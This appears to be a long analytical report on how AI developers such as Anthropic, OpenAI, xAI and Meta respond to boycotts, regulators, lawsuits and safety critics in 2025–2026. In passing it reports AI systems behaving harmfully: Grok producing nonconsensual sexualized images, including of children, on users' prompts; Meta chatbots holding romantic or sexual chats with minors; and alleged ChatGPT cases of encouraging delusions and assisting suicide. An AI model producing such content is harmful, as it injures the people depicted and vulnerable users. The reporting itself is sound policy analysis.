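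The effect on the number of ChatGPT users was much smaller. Daily American users fell by 13% on Saturday, perhaps partly because it was a weekend, and by Sunday were only 2% below the previous week's level. Worldwide, daily users rose by 3% on Monday. ChatGPT's mobile audience was 60 times as large as Claude's, so even if Claude had doubled its audience entirely with former ChatGPT users, ChatGPT would have lost less than 2% of its own.

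Uninstalls were still rising on March 3, so these early figures do not cover the whole protest. But Emarketer later forecast that ChatGPT would have almost seven times as many American users as Claude, so the boycott, like most of those King studied, probably did little lasting damage to sales.

The protest also shows which company decisions consumers notice. Anthropic's withdrawal of its pause promise took effect on February 24, the day Hegseth met Amodei. The withdrawal angered safety researchers, but people downloaded Claude in record numbers that week. A refusal to help with surveillance or killer robots is much easier for the public to understand than a change to the conditions for a pause.

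### The price of refusing

The Pentagon carried out its threat against Anthropic. On March 3 Hegseth formally determined that using Claude in the department's systems was a significant supply-chain risk, and three days later the department ordered staff to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days. The Pentagon was punishing a developer for keeping a safety restriction, whereas the consumers leaving ChatGPT wanted stronger restrictions.

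The government's first measures went well beyond canceling a contract. Hegseth's declaration effectively barred Pentagon contractors from doing any business with Anthropic, according to City AM's *OpenAI rewrites Pentagon AI deal following backlash*. That could have scared off businesses that had no interest in the dispute. Amazon, Google and Microsoft, whose marketplaces Anthropic depends on, all sell services to the military.

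Anthropic sued the government in March. On August 27, Judge Rita Lin ruled that the government had illegally punished the company for criticizing it. She found that officials wanted to make an example of Anthropic for its "arrogance" and had no real basis to think it would sabotage its model (Fortune, *Judge*, 2026). Her order left the Pentagon free to stop buying Claude (Popular AI, *The Pentagon can stop buying Claude*, 2026), but not to order other agencies to cut ties with Anthropic or to interfere with contractors' unrelated business.

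Anthropic lost a narrower case on September 25, when a federal appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold the Pentagon's exclusion of Claude under a different law. *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the majority pointed to restrictions built into Claude that had more than once stopped it from doing what government users asked. The majority concluded that the Pentagon had acted because of a contract term, not because of Anthropic's support for regulation. On October 13, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case. The court had not decided by November 20, when *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* (Morse, 2026) predicted that it would probably agree to a rehearing.

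Anthropic's revenue nevertheless more than tripled between the end of 2025 and April 2026. Its refusal brought it new users and publicity, but demand for its programming tools probably explains far more of the growth. Anthropic may still have lost some sales because of the dispute. It warned investors in its prospectus that the government's actions and attitude could reduce its revenue and damage its relationships with customers, according to Business Standard's *Anthropic warns govt actions could hurt revenue, customer relationships* (2026).

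Anthropic could afford to lose a military contract because thousands of businesses were buying Claude. A smaller company that relied on the government for most of its income might have had to accept the Pentagon's terms or close. The Pentagon's threat could also discourage developers from adopting restrictions, since Anthropic would have faced no ultimatum if its contract had contained no restrictions.

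### The Pentagon's purchase of Grok

xAI agreed to supply Grok for classified military work in the same week that Hegseth threatened Anthropic, according to Engadget. Amodei wrote that the Pentagon would sign only with companies that accepted "any lawful use," so xAI had presumably accepted that term.

The deal came weeks after the scandal over Grok's sexualized images. Neither the scandal nor former employees' complaints about safety kept xAI out of some of the government's most sensitive systems. Musk resists restrictions on what a chatbot may do. Safety critics count this against xAI, but it may even have appealed to a buyer that was trying to remove such restrictions.

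Google could face the same choice. In 2018 it withdrew from Project Maven, a Pentagon program that used AI to analyze drone footage, after thousands of employees protested. By March 2026 it was reportedly discussing the use of Gemini on classified systems, even though hundreds of its employees had signed "We Will Not Be Divided."

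## Legal exposure and political ambitions

In its dispute with Anthropic, the Pentagon was acting partly as a customer, but governments also make and enforce the law. They can fine a developer, block its product or take it to court, and a company that fears this may concede to critics even if it cares little about its reputation. Developers also want a say in the laws that will govern them, and officials are more likely to listen to a company they trust, which gives developers another reason to meet critics' demands. However, a developer can also spend money to help elect officials who are more sympathetic to it.

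### The Grok image scandal

In late December 2025, large numbers of X users began asking Grok to undress people in photographs. They replied to a woman's picture with a prompt such as "put her in a bikini," and Grok often posted an altered version publicly. The altered pictures included sexual images of children, 23,000 or more according to Vergnolle (2026) in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act*.

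Grok had been able to do this for months. Michigan Public's *Elon Musk's X faces bans and investigations over nonconsensual bikini images* (2026) reports that Kolina Koltai, an investigator at the research group Bellingcat, noticed in May 2025 that it responded to requests to take off a woman's clothes.

On January 3, X blamed its users, warning that anyone who prompted Grok to make illegal content would face the same consequences as someone who uploaded it. Journalists who asked about the problem received only the reply "legacy media lies," according to the Associated Press' *Grok blocked from undressing images with AI in places where it's illegal* (2026). Musk suggested that governments were singling out his platform, since other companies' tools could do the same thing. Google's and OpenAI's image generators could also put real people in bikinis, but they did not post the results beneath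 the victim's own photograph.

Ofcom, Britain's communications regulator, contacted X on January 5 and gave it until Friday, January 9, to explain how it was protecting British users (Ofcom, 2026). X replied in time. That Friday, Grok users began seeing a message that only paying subscribers could generate images, according to *The Grok Nudify Controversy* (NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, 2026). Liz Kendall, Britain's technology secretary, called it insulting that anyone could still use the service by paying for it.

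Indonesia blocked Grok on Saturday, January 10, and Malaysia followed on Sunday. Ofcom opened a formal investigation on Monday. Rob Bonta, California's attorney general, announced another on Wednesday, and late that day X introduced two limits. *Musk's xAI curbs sexually explicit image generation in Grok* (Kapoor, 2026) quotes the announcement. The first limit was supposed to stop Grok's account on X from editing photos to show real people in revealing clothes. The second stopped users from generating such images with Grok on X, but only "in those jurisdictions where it's illegal."

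The next morning, the Associated Press found that non-paying users could still edit images through a button on X and through Grok's separate website and app. A free account in California could still produce images of people in bikinis. On January 16 Bonta demanded that xAI stop creating and distributing the illegal images, as the California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Sends Cease and Desist Letter to xAI* (2026) announced. He gave the company until January 20 to confirm that it had stopped, according to Digital Policy Alert's *California Attorney General issued cease and desist demand to xAI* (2026).

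### What critics and regulators obtained

X at first gave critics little except a denial and a warning to its users. But NPR reporters examined Grok's public images and found that it had quietly stopped producing images of scantily clad women several days into January, before any country blocked it, although it still sometimes produced men in bikinis. Bad publicity could have prompted that change, but so could legal trouble, since French ministers had reported Grok to prosecutors on January 2.

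The announced restrictions followed official action closely. The limit to subscribers came on the day of Ofcom's deadline, and the broader limits came four days after the first national block. In the cost inequality, the risk of losing whole markets had risen sharply, a danger that SpaceX later described in its prospectus. Governments that blocked Grok could also offer to restore access in return for changes. The Philippines blocked it on January 16 and relented five days later, after xAI promised to remove certain tools. Malaysia restored access on January 23, after X announced further safeguards.

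But X conceded little beyond what the law could demand. Many critics wanted Grok to stop generating images that undressed people without their consent, in every country. X prevented users from generating such images only where they were illegal, and Ofcom had pointed out that British law does not require a platform to restrict what people in other countries see. The new limits also applied only to Grok on X, not to the separate Grok app. Ofcom decided on February 3 that xAI was outside its jurisdiction in the case, according to Digital Policy Alert (2026). The company could not have known this in January, but its lawyers may have noticed the gap in Ofcom's jurisdiction.

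Critics still influenced the outcome, because regulators need evidence. The Paris nonprofit AI Forensics had analyzed more than 20,000 of Grok's images and found that over half showed people in "minimal attire," about 2% of whom appeared to be minors. Campaign groups, including the Center for Countering Digital Hate, also provided evidence that Ofcom credited in May 2026 when it described how hate and terrorist content persisted on large social networks. X promised Ofcom to review suspected cases within 24 hours on average but did not answer a reporter's request for comment, according to News4JAX's *UK media regulator says X promises to crack down* (2026). By October X had met its speed targets, but Ofcom still had serious concerns, according to The News International's *UK media watchdog warns X over illegal hate content* (2026).

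Regulators have been much quicker to get promises from X than to punish it. Ofcom's *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026) was still open in October, with no findings. Ofcom had discovered that some users could see pornography on X without proving their age. X fixed this immediately, and Ofcom set that part of the case aside. The European Commission was still investigating Grok in December. Vergnolle found that X had left Grok out of all three annual risk reports it had filed under the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms.

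Ofcom can fine X up to £18 million or 10% of its qualifying worldwide revenue, whichever is greater. If all of xAI's 2025 revenue of $3.2 billion counted, the maximum would be about $320 million. Ofcom can also ask a court to make advertisers or internet providers cut off a service. Ofcom can start this process only while a breach continues, according to *Online Safety Act*, a letter from an Ofcom director to a parliamentary committee (Griffiths, 2026). A service can therefore avoid the process by blocking British users or fixing the fault in time.

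Musk also has the support of the American government. In late 2025 the EU fined X €120 million, partly because its blue checkmarks could mislead users. In July 2026 the European Commission approved X's plan to comply (MediaPost, *EU Approves X Action Plan To Reverse Violations Of DSA*, 2026), but X continued to fight the fine in court. In September the US Justice Department took X's side. This was the department's second intervention for one of Musk's companies in three months (Cook and Chan, *EU vows to defend its stand against X*, 2026). The first was in a civil rights lawsuit over gas turbines at an xAI data center. This support may lead Musk to expect less harm from regulators, which would give him less reason to concede.

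### OpenAI's bargain with two attorneys general

Regulators have more power over a company that needs their consent. In December 2024 OpenAI proposed to turn its business into a public benefit corporation that its nonprofit parent would no longer control. The nonprofit was a Delaware corporation based in California, and the attorneys general of both states oversee charities. Either could have sued to stop OpenAI from abandoning its charitable purpose or selling the nonprofit's assets too cheaply.

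Even a delay in restructuring past the end of 2025 would have allowed SoftBank, the Japanese investor leading OpenAI's $40 billion funding round, to reduce the round to $20 billion.

In April 2025 former employees and prominent researchers, including the Nobel laureate Geoffrey Hinton, published an open letter called "Not For Private Gain." It asked Bonta and Kathy Jennings, Delaware's attorney general, to keep the nonprofit in charge. On May 5 OpenAI announced that the nonprofit would keep control and said it had made the decision after talks with civic leaders and both attorneys general.

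The review then turned to ChatGPT. In September Bonta and Jennings wrote to OpenAI that its safeguards had not worked, citing a California teenager's suicide and a murder-suicide in Connecticut, both after long conversations with the chatbot. OpenAI had announced parental controls three days earlier, a week after the teenager's parents sued, and introduced them at the end of the month. The lawsuit and the press coverage probably did more to bring about those controls than the letter did.

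The attorneys general let the restructuring go ahead on October 28, 2025, in return for written promises. OpenAI gave the foundation its powers over directors and releases, and agreed that on questions of safety and security, the directors of the business must consider only its mission, not shareholders' financial interests. The chair of the foundation's safety committee may attend all of the business's board meetings. OpenAI also promised to give the attorneys general advance notice of major governance changes and to stay in California.

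These promises are among the most binding concessions any developer has made, but it is hard to divide the credit between the critics and the attorneys general. Both wanted the same main change, but only the attorneys general could have blocked the deal. The critics did not get everything they wanted, since OpenAI abolished its cap on investors' profits. Public officials could negotiate a compromise that left the company free to raise money, which many of the letter's signatories would have liked to prevent.

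Eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI on October 14, 2026, after Florida had done so in June (Tech Policy Press, *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, 2026). They allege that OpenAI presented ChatGPT as safe, especially for children, when it was not. According to the complaints, the chatbot encouraged delusions, gave dangerous medical advice and sometimes assisted with suicide or violence. OpenAI defends its protections for young users and says it wants to work with the states on industry-wide policies.

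Lawsuits like these may produce safer products, but they can also make a company less candid. A frank apology or a published test result may become evidence against the company, so its lawyers may oppose disclosures that its safety researchers would favor.

### Positions on new laws

In 2024, Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047, California's first attempt to regulate catastrophic risk from AI. The bill would have required developers to take reasonable care to prevent catastrophes and to be able to shut a model down. OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed it. Anthropic asked for amendments, then wrote that the benefits of the revised bill probably outweighed its costs. Musk supported the bill, although a strict version might have burdened xAI as much as any other developer.

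Its successor, SB 53, mainly requires transparency. Anthropic endorsed it in September 2025, saying that it would prefer a federal law but that AI would advance before Congress acted. It also argued that without a legal requirement, developers might cut back on testing and disclosure to compete. The bill largely required what Anthropic was already doing, so Anthropic would have to change little, while its rivals would have to meet the same requirements.

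OpenAI did not formally oppose SB 53. Its policy chief, Chris Lehane, wrote to Newsom in August 2025 to ask that California treat a developer as compliant if it had signed the EU's code or an agreement with the federal government. He said he worried that inconsistent state rules would slow American companies down. After Newsom signed the law, Meta called it a positive step toward balanced regulation. Chamber of Progress, a trade group that Google helps fund, had opposed the bill.

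A company can try to appear reasonable to a governor while intimidating the people who lobby him. In August 2025 a sheriff's deputy delivered a subpoena from OpenAI to Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at Encode who supported SB 53. The company demanded, among other things, his private messages about the bill. OpenAI said it wanted to know whether Musk, whom it was fighting in court, was funding its critics. Joshua Achiam, a senior employee who worked on OpenAI's mission, wrote publicly that this "doesn't seem great."

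New York's legislature went further than California's. The version of the RAISE Act it passed in June 2025 would have barred developers from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, with penalties of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. Technology companies and investors lobbied against it. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December only after legislators had agreed to bring it close to SB 53, drop the ban and cut the maximum penalties to $1 million and $3 million. OpenAI and Anthropic expressed support for the result but asked for a national standard.

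The developers split differently over the EU's Code of Practice in July 2025. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed all of it, although Google warned that European rules could slow the development of AI. Meta refused to sign, and Joel Kaplan, its head of global affairs, said the code created legal uncertainty and went far beyond the AI Act. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, saying that other parts of the law and the code would harm innovation and that the copyright provisions were an overreach.

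xAI's choice is consistent with Musk's support for SB 1047. He seems readier to accept rules about catastrophe than rules about what a company may copy or what its chatbot may produce. In December 2025 xAI sued California over a different law, which requires developers to summarize their training data, arguing that it violated the company's trade secrets and free speech. But signing the safety chapter did not give xAI a strong safety program, as its failing grade in the 2026 AI Safety Index shows. Support for a rule is poor evidence that a company already behaves as the rule requires.

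### Political spending

Some developers and their executives are also trying to influence who writes the next laws. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, helped fund Leading the Future, a political committee that began in August 2025 with more than $100 million in commitments, much of it from technology investors. The committee wants one national policy in place of many state laws. Its first target was Alex Bores, a sponsor of the RAISE Act who was running for Congress. Brockman gave his own money, but this was awkward for OpenAI, which supported the final version of the act while its president was helping to pay for a campaign against one of the act's sponsors.

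In February 2026 Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, a group that supports candidates who favor stronger AI safeguards. By then Meta had committed $65 million to its own committees, which back state politicians friendly to the industry. Musk had spent more than $290 million on the 2024 election, mostly to help Trump and other Republicans, and AI regulation was not his main cause.

A company that wants to influence policy can therefore respond to safety criticism in opposite ways. If it hopes the law will require what it already does, it gains from early concessions because it can cite them as proof that the rule is practical. Amodei gave roughly this reason for Anthropic's training delay. If the company wants fewer rules, a concession could weaken its case by showing that it can afford to comply, so it has more reason to lobby or make a prosocial claim. OpenAI has used some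 of both approaches, perhaps because it wants federal rules but fears stricter ones from the states.

Anthropic's critics can object that it is also buying influence, and that rules written around its existing practices would favor it over smaller competitors. In October 2025, David Sacks, a technology investor who was then Trump's AI adviser, accused it of pursuing "regulatory capture," or shaping regulation for its own benefit. Anthropic would endorse SB 53 whether it acted from self-interest or sincere concern, so its response to a law that hurt it more than its rivals would be a better test of its motives.

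### What the laws require

California's SB 53 applies to developers that train models with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and it imposes its heaviest duties on those with annual revenue above $500 million. These large developers must publish and follow a safety framework, publish a report with each new frontier model, tell the state about critical safety incidents, and send it summaries of the catastrophic risks of using models internally. New York's law imposes similar duties. The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most powerful models to evaluate them, reduce serious risks, and protect the models from theft. Meta refused to sign the EU's code of practice, but it must still obey the act and show its compliance in some other way.

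| | SB 53 | RAISE Act | EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | January 2026 | January 2027 | August 2025, with fines from August 2026 |
| Time to report a serious incident | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours | 2 to 15 days under the code |
| Largest penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | 3% of worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher |

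The American penalties are tiny for companies of this size. At its current rate of about $50 billion a year, OpenAI takes in $1 million roughly every ten minutes. The maximum European fine on the same revenue would be $1.5 billion. A developer that breaks SB 53 has more to fear from the news that it broke the law than from the fine, so much of the law's deterrent effect still comes from the threat to the developer's reputation.

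But the law changes which actions improve a company's reputation. When safety frameworks were voluntary, publishing one distinguished OpenAI from xAI. Now both must publish one, so critics can only compare how good the documents are and whether the companies follow them. A developer that does the legal minimum can also answer anyone who asks for more by saying that it complies with the law.

The law also gives critics more leverage, because breaking a promise may now be illegal. In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of violating SB 53 by releasing a programming model, GPT-5.3-Codex, without the safeguards that the company's own framework required for models with high cybersecurity risk. OpenAI denied breaking the law. It said the framework required those safeguards only for models that could also work alone for long periods, but acknowledged that the wording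 was ambiguous. Without the law, the dispute would have been only about whether OpenAI had kept its word, but now the attorney general could in principle take the company to court.

A developer can avoid that danger by promising less. SB 53 lets it weaken its framework at any time if it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days. The law may therefore encourage vaguer frameworks, even as it makes companies more careful to follow the ones they have.

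### The White House accord

On September 29, 2026, Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX agreed on a voluntary accord. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that it covers internal controls, audits and board oversight. *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (The Straits Times, 2026) adds that the companies promised protections against models gaining unintended access to computer systems, and that Trump planned a ten-person board to oversee AI safety. Basu (2026) summarized the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves" in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*.

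The September accord set no deadlines. The White House published some on December 3, after its AI task force met with the six companies (The Jerusalem Post, *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*). *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) lists them. By December 31, each company is to form an internal team to monitor model safety, hire an outside auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls. By January 31, 2027, it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls. It will also "aim" to hold a meeting of an independent board committee to review compliance. The auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

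This would be a striking change for SpaceX, given Musk's scorn for safety departments. The government has obtained a promise that researchers, former employees and campaigners could not. Musk had reasons to please this government, since the Justice Department had just defended his companies in two court cases. It is too early to call the promise a concession, because the first deadline has not passed and a company could meet it by giving two existing engineers new titles.

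Meta's signature is easier to reconcile with its earlier choices. It refused the European code but accepted American commitments that carry no penalty. The accord also does not call for a slowdown, so Zuckerberg could sign it without dropping his objection to a joint pause. He told reporters that companies needed to build public confidence that the technology works as intended, according to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*.

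Signing together made the commitments easier to accept, because no company had to fear facing audits that its rivals avoided. It may also have given the six some influence over future law. Open Magazine reports that the White House is considering whether to make the framework binding, and companies that have already chosen their own auditors and written their own standards will be well placed to argue that the law should accept both.

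## Meta and X after years of platform controversies

Facebook and Twitter, now X, faced years of public anger over hate speech, privacy and children's safety before their owners became leading AI developers. In its strongest form, the inoculation hypothesis is that critics can do almost no further damage to a company with such a history. People likely to lose trust in it have already done so. Its leaders have watched users and advertisers leave in protest and then come back. The employees who were most ashamed of it have resigned, and newer ones knew its record when they joined. If this is right, Meta and xAI should mostly ignore or attack people who criticize their AI.

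### The Facebook boycott and the Haugen documents

In 2020, civil rights groups asked companies to stop advertising on Facebook during July because of its handling of hate speech and misinformation. More than 1,000 of Facebook's 9 million advertisers publicly joined the boycott, according to *More Than 1,000 Companies Boycotted Facebook. Did It Work?* (Hsu and Lutz, 2020). Zuckerberg reportedly told employees that the advertisers would be back "soon enough" (Fortune, 2020).

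Facebook's revenue for that quarter rose 22% to about $21.5 billion. Growth was seven percentage points lower than a year earlier, a difference of about $1.2 billion, but the boycott probably explains little of that. Hsu and Lutz reported that the 100 biggest advertisers spent 12% less in July, a drop of only about $30 million. According to Axios' *Facebook hate-speech boycott had little effect on revenue* (2020), most of Facebook's income came from small businesses, so even a thousand famous brands could not do much harm. The timing also helped Facebook because the pandemic was pushing businesses to sell online, as Adweek noted.

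Zuckerberg was broadly right about the advertisers. In an August survey cited in eMarketer's *Despite media attention, this summer’s Facebook ad boycott* (2020), 63% of the American ad buyers who had pulled social media advertising planned to resume before the end of the year.

But Facebook did tighten its rules in the months around the boycott, banning posts that denied the Holocaust, showed people in blackface or promoted Jewish stereotypes, Fortune reported. The campaign may have helped win these concessions without costing Facebook much money, which would fit King's finding that boycotts work mainly through publicity.

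In 2021 Frances Haugen, a former Facebook product manager, gave thousands of pages of the company's internal documents to *The Wall Street Journal* and the Securities and Exchange Commission. According to one slide, Instagram made body image problems worse for one in three teenage girls. Facebook's revenue kept growing after the disclosures. The company said that the press had misrepresented its research, but it suspended work on a version of Instagram for children under 13. It also restricted employees' access to some internal safety discussions, which made another leak harder.

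State attorneys general had already begun investigating Instagram by the end of 2021, when Facebook's leaders could reasonably have concluded that scandals pass. Many of them sued Meta in 2023, accusing it, much as Haugen had, of knowing that its products harmed young people and lying about it. In August 2026, about a week into the trial, Meta agreed to pay up to $18 billion over ten years, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *Meta settles with states in landmark social media addiction trial* (2026). It also agreed to limit users under 18 to two hours a day unless a parent lifts the limit. An independent auditor is to check for five years how well the changes work, according to the Illinois Attorney General.

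Meta admitted no wrongdoing and presented the settlement as a new industry standard that TikTok and YouTube should adopt (Meta (2026)). Its revenue in 2025 was $201 billion, according to Newsday, so a payment of $1.8 billion a year is about three days' revenue. Its shares rose by about 1% on the day of the settlement. Meta had outlasted the publicity from the scandal, but five years later it faced the same accusations in court, and the changes to its apps are among the largest concessions in its history.

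### Musk and the advertisers who left X

Musk bought Twitter in October 2022 and fired many of its moderators. He said advertising revenue had fallen by about half by July 2023. That November he endorsed an antisemitic post, and Media Matters, a liberal watchdog group, reported that ads were appearing next to pro-Nazi posts. Apple, Disney, IBM and other large companies stopped advertising on the platform.

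Musk called his own post foolish, but at a public event he accused the advertisers of blackmail and told them, with an obscenity, to go away. X sued Media Matters the same month. In August 2024 it sued the World Federation of Advertisers and several of its members, alleging an illegal boycott. Within days the federation closed the small program at the center of the lawsuit, saying it could not afford the legal fight.

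This episode fits the inoculation hypothesis less well than it first seems. Facebook's leaders had learned that a boycott would cost them little, whereas Musk defied his advertisers after he had already lost a lot of money. Twitter had relied heavily on big brands and lacked Facebook's millions of small advertisers. Some brands later returned, perhaps partly because they feared a lawsuit or wanted to please an ally of the president. But in 2025 forecasters still expected X to earn only about half as much from advertising as Twitter had in 2021.

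Musk has also taken critics of his AI products to court. In July 2026 xAI sued to block a Minnesota law against apps that digitally undress people. A judge refused to suspend the law before it took effect, mainly because xAI had waited nearly three months to sue, according to Techdirt. Although the site is critical of Musk, it thought the state had drafted the law badly and xAI had a good case, so the suit was more than an attack on critics.

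xAI has sometimes answered a scandal with openness. In 2025 it said that unauthorized changes to Grok's system prompt had caused two embarrassments, one involving political censorship and the other racially charged remarks. It then published the prompts and promised to keep them up to date, according to the Future of Life Institute. None of the other four developers except Anthropic publishes its system prompts. The disclosure cost xAI little and supported its claim that the changes were unauthorized. When the institute finished collecting evidence in June 2026, xAI had last updated the published prompts in December.

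### Meta's chatbot rules for minors

On August 14, 2025, Reuters revealed an internal Meta document of more than 200 pages that set out for staff what the company's chatbots could say (Global News, *Meta AI rules let bots hold ‘sensual’ chats with kids, report shows*). The rules allowed a chatbot to "engage a child in conversations that are romantic or sensual" and to praise the body of a shirtless eight-year-old, though they prohibited describing a child under 13 as sexually desirable. They also allowed a chatbot to argue that Black people are less intelligent than white people. Meta's legal, policy and engineering staff and its chief ethicist had approved the document.

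Meta removed the passages on romance with children after Reuters asked about them but before the story appeared. Its spokesman, Andy Stone, called them erroneous and said that Meta's policies already prohibited such conversations, though he conceded that enforcement had been inconsistent. Meta did not change other passages that Reuters had questioned, and it would not release the revised rules, so outsiders could not check what had changed.

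*The Wall Street Journal* had already reported that Meta's chatbots engaged in sexual role-play with teenagers. Meta could treat those conversations as failures to follow its rules, but it could not say the same of a document its executives had approved. That may be why it acted within days this time.

The story angered members of both parties in Congress. Josh Hawley, a Republican senator, wrote to Zuckerberg the next day, demanding that Meta preserve its records for an investigation. In *Hawley Letter to Meta re AI Chatbots Engaging Romantically with Kids* (Hawley, 2025), he complained that the company had made retractions "only after this alarming content came to light." Edward Markey, a Democrat who had written to Zuckerberg about Meta's chatbots in 2023, made a similar complaint.

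About two weeks after the story, Meta said it would train its chatbots not to discuss self-harm or romance with teenagers (The Decoder, 2025). In September the Federal Trade Commission ordered Meta and six other companies to explain how they protected children who used their chatbots. Meta announced new parental controls in October. In January 2026, shortly before a trial in New Mexico over child safety, Meta said it would suspend teenagers' access to its AI characters until a new version was ready.

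On the scale of responses, this is a partial concession that grew over five months. Publicity almost certainly caused the first change, because no regulator had yet acted. Legal pressure probably mattered more in the later ones. The pressure has continued. On the day of the Instagram settlement, Colorado's attorney general said that chatbots "pose a comparable concern" (Whitford and Miller, 2026, *AI chatbots offer next front for US state AGs following Meta settlement*).

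Meta began changing these rules before the story was public, which the strongest form of the inoculation hypothesis cannot explain. A weaker form explains it, because Meta did nothing until journalists obtained the rules, and at first changed only the indefensible part.

### The order against Sarah Wynn-Williams

Meta has been far less accommodating to Sarah Wynn-Williams, its former director of global public policy. It fired her in 2017, and she signed a severance agreement that barred her from disparaging the company. In March 2025 she published *Careless People*, a memoir harshly critical of Zuckerberg and other executives. An emergency arbitrator temporarily barred her from promoting the book, ruling that Meta would otherwise suffer "immediate and irreparable loss" (Insurance Journal (2025)).

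Meta is seeking $50,000 for each violation of the agreement. In March 2026 it asked for a further $1,500 per violation, according to PPC Land. Wynn-Williams sued in June to overturn both the order and the agreement. *‘Careless People’ author claims Meta surveilled her for a year* (Ortutay, 2026) reports her allegation that Meta's representatives attended and photographed her public appearances, at which she said nothing about the company. She says Meta also objected to her sitting silently on a festival panel because the other panelists were critics of the company.

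Meta replies that its former employee's memoir is full of false claims and that she took a large payment in return for her promise. Law360's *Facebook Whistleblower Fights For Right To Promote Memoir* reports that the payment was $780,000. She says she signed under duress. The order was still in force in early December, when *Meta Has Legally Gagged a Former Employee From Spilling Its Dark Secrets* (Wilkins, 2026) quoted an essay in which she described censoring herself and wrote, "I am scared."

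OpenAI gave up most of its non-disparagement agreements in less than a week in 2024. Meta has enforced this one for 21 months, even as it drew repeated bad press and the book became a bestseller. This is the best evidence for inoculation in Meta's recent record, because a company worried about its image would probably have stopped once the order drew more attention than the memoir.

The two cases differ in other ways. OpenAI's terms threatened the shares of its current staff, who could complain to Altman in person. Wynn-Williams had left Meta eight years before her book appeared, and little of her criticism concerned the dangers of AI. Meta may also worry that other former employees might write books if it let her break the agreement without consequences. She alleges that Meta wants to frighten them, and Baron and Diermeier's work on reputation suggests why a company might accept some bad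 publicity to do so.

The dispute also affects how much Meta's AI researchers can trust its promises to protect whistleblowers. The Future of Life Institute scored companies on whether their policies say that non-disparagement agreements cannot prevent employees from reporting safety problems. Anthropic and Google got 9 out of 10 and OpenAI got 7, while Meta got 0.

### The safety reports for Muse

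During the same period, Meta began publishing much more about the dangers of its AI models. In April 2026 it released Muse Spark, the first model from Wang's division, with a new safety framework. Meta's *Scaling How We Build and Test Our Most Advanced AI* (2026) says the framework adds loss of control to the risks already covered, cyberattacks and chemical and biological weapons. Meta also promised reports on its test results, its reasons for releasing each model and the weaknesses it had not yet fixed.

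Meta has published several of these reports. In the July 9 report on Muse Spark 1.1, Meta acknowledges that the model reached the company's "high risk" threshold before safeguards were added (Meta (2026)). Meta released the model after judging that the safeguards had reduced the risk enough. Teams for preparedness, red teaming (attacking a model to find its weaknesses) and alignment helped write the report.

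The Future of Life Institute's reviewers praised the analysis in Meta's framework of how disasters might happen, but noted that some thresholds were secret and that the board had no stated power over releases. Meta had also promised a document on how its models should behave, but had not published it by June. The reports did not prevent the privacy failures that Muse users encountered in the autumn. Still, Meta published a finding of high risk, which it would have had little reason to do if it had stopped caring what critics thought.

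The leaders Meta hired in 2025 are one likely cause. Under them, Meta rebuilt its AI systems over the nine months before Muse Spark, according to Fortune (2026). Wang had previously run Scale AI, a company that supplies training data and tests to AI developers. University of Maryland's *UMD Framework Used to Test Safety of Meta’s New AI Model* reports that Meta tested Muse Spark with a method that Scale AI researchers had helped develop. Even if the scandals had hardened Meta's older staff against criticism, there is no reason they would have hardened newcomers from other AI companies, who had not spent a decade defending Facebook.

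The law is at least as likely a cause. California's SB 53, which requires such frameworks and reports, took effect three months before Meta published this one. The law's influence is easiest to see in a channel that Meta described to the Future of Life Institute, which will let employees report any "specific and substantial danger to the public health or safety" from a catastrophic risk. That is almost exactly the wording of SB 53. Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, will be among those who receive the reports, including any about him.

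Business customers may have mattered too. Meta let anyone download its earlier Llama models for free, but it now sells access to Muse and needs customers to trust it with their data. There is less evidence for this than for the other two causes. None of the three causes depends on Meta having become more sensitive to bad publicity.

### Recent falls and long-standing bad reputations

King's finding about companies whose reputations have recently fallen seems to contradict the inoculation hypothesis. If a damaged reputation makes a company more likely to concede to critics, Meta should be among the most likely to concede.

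The contradiction disappears if the first few scandals do most of the damage to a company's reputation. As a hypothetical example, suppose a customer thinks there is a 10% chance that a company is careless, and that a careless company is five times as likely as a careful one to have a scandal. Each scandal then multiplies the odds that the company is careless by five.

| Scandal | Chance of carelessness before | Chance after | Increase |
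|---|---|---|---|
| First | 10.0% | 35.7% | 25.7 points |
| Second | 35.7% | 73.5% | 37.8 points |
| Third | 73.5% | 93.3% | 19.8 points |
| Fourth | 93.3% | 98.6% | 5.3 points |

The second scandal does more damage than the first because the customer was already starting to doubt the company, so a company whose reputation has just slipped has a strong reason to concede. By the fourth, the customer has almost made up their mind. In May 2024, OpenAI was probably near the second row of the table, while Meta had passed the fourth row long before it released Muse.

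King measured recent changes in reputation and did not test companies that the public had disliked for years, so his study cannot confirm this account. His work with Soule gives some reason to doubt it, because a record of earlier protests did not weaken investors' reactions.

A company also has more than one reputation. Someone who has long assumed that Meta is careless with personal data may still be shocked to learn that its executives approved romantic chats with children. For that kind of accusation, customers' opinions may again be among those that matter most to Meta, which would help explain why it so quickly removed the passages allowing such chats.

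### Advertising and founder control

Meta might have resisted critics just as firmly without its past scandals. It has too many advertisers for critics to organize, its users would have to leave their friends behind to punish it, and Zuckerberg controls most of the shareholder votes. All of this was true before most of the scandals.

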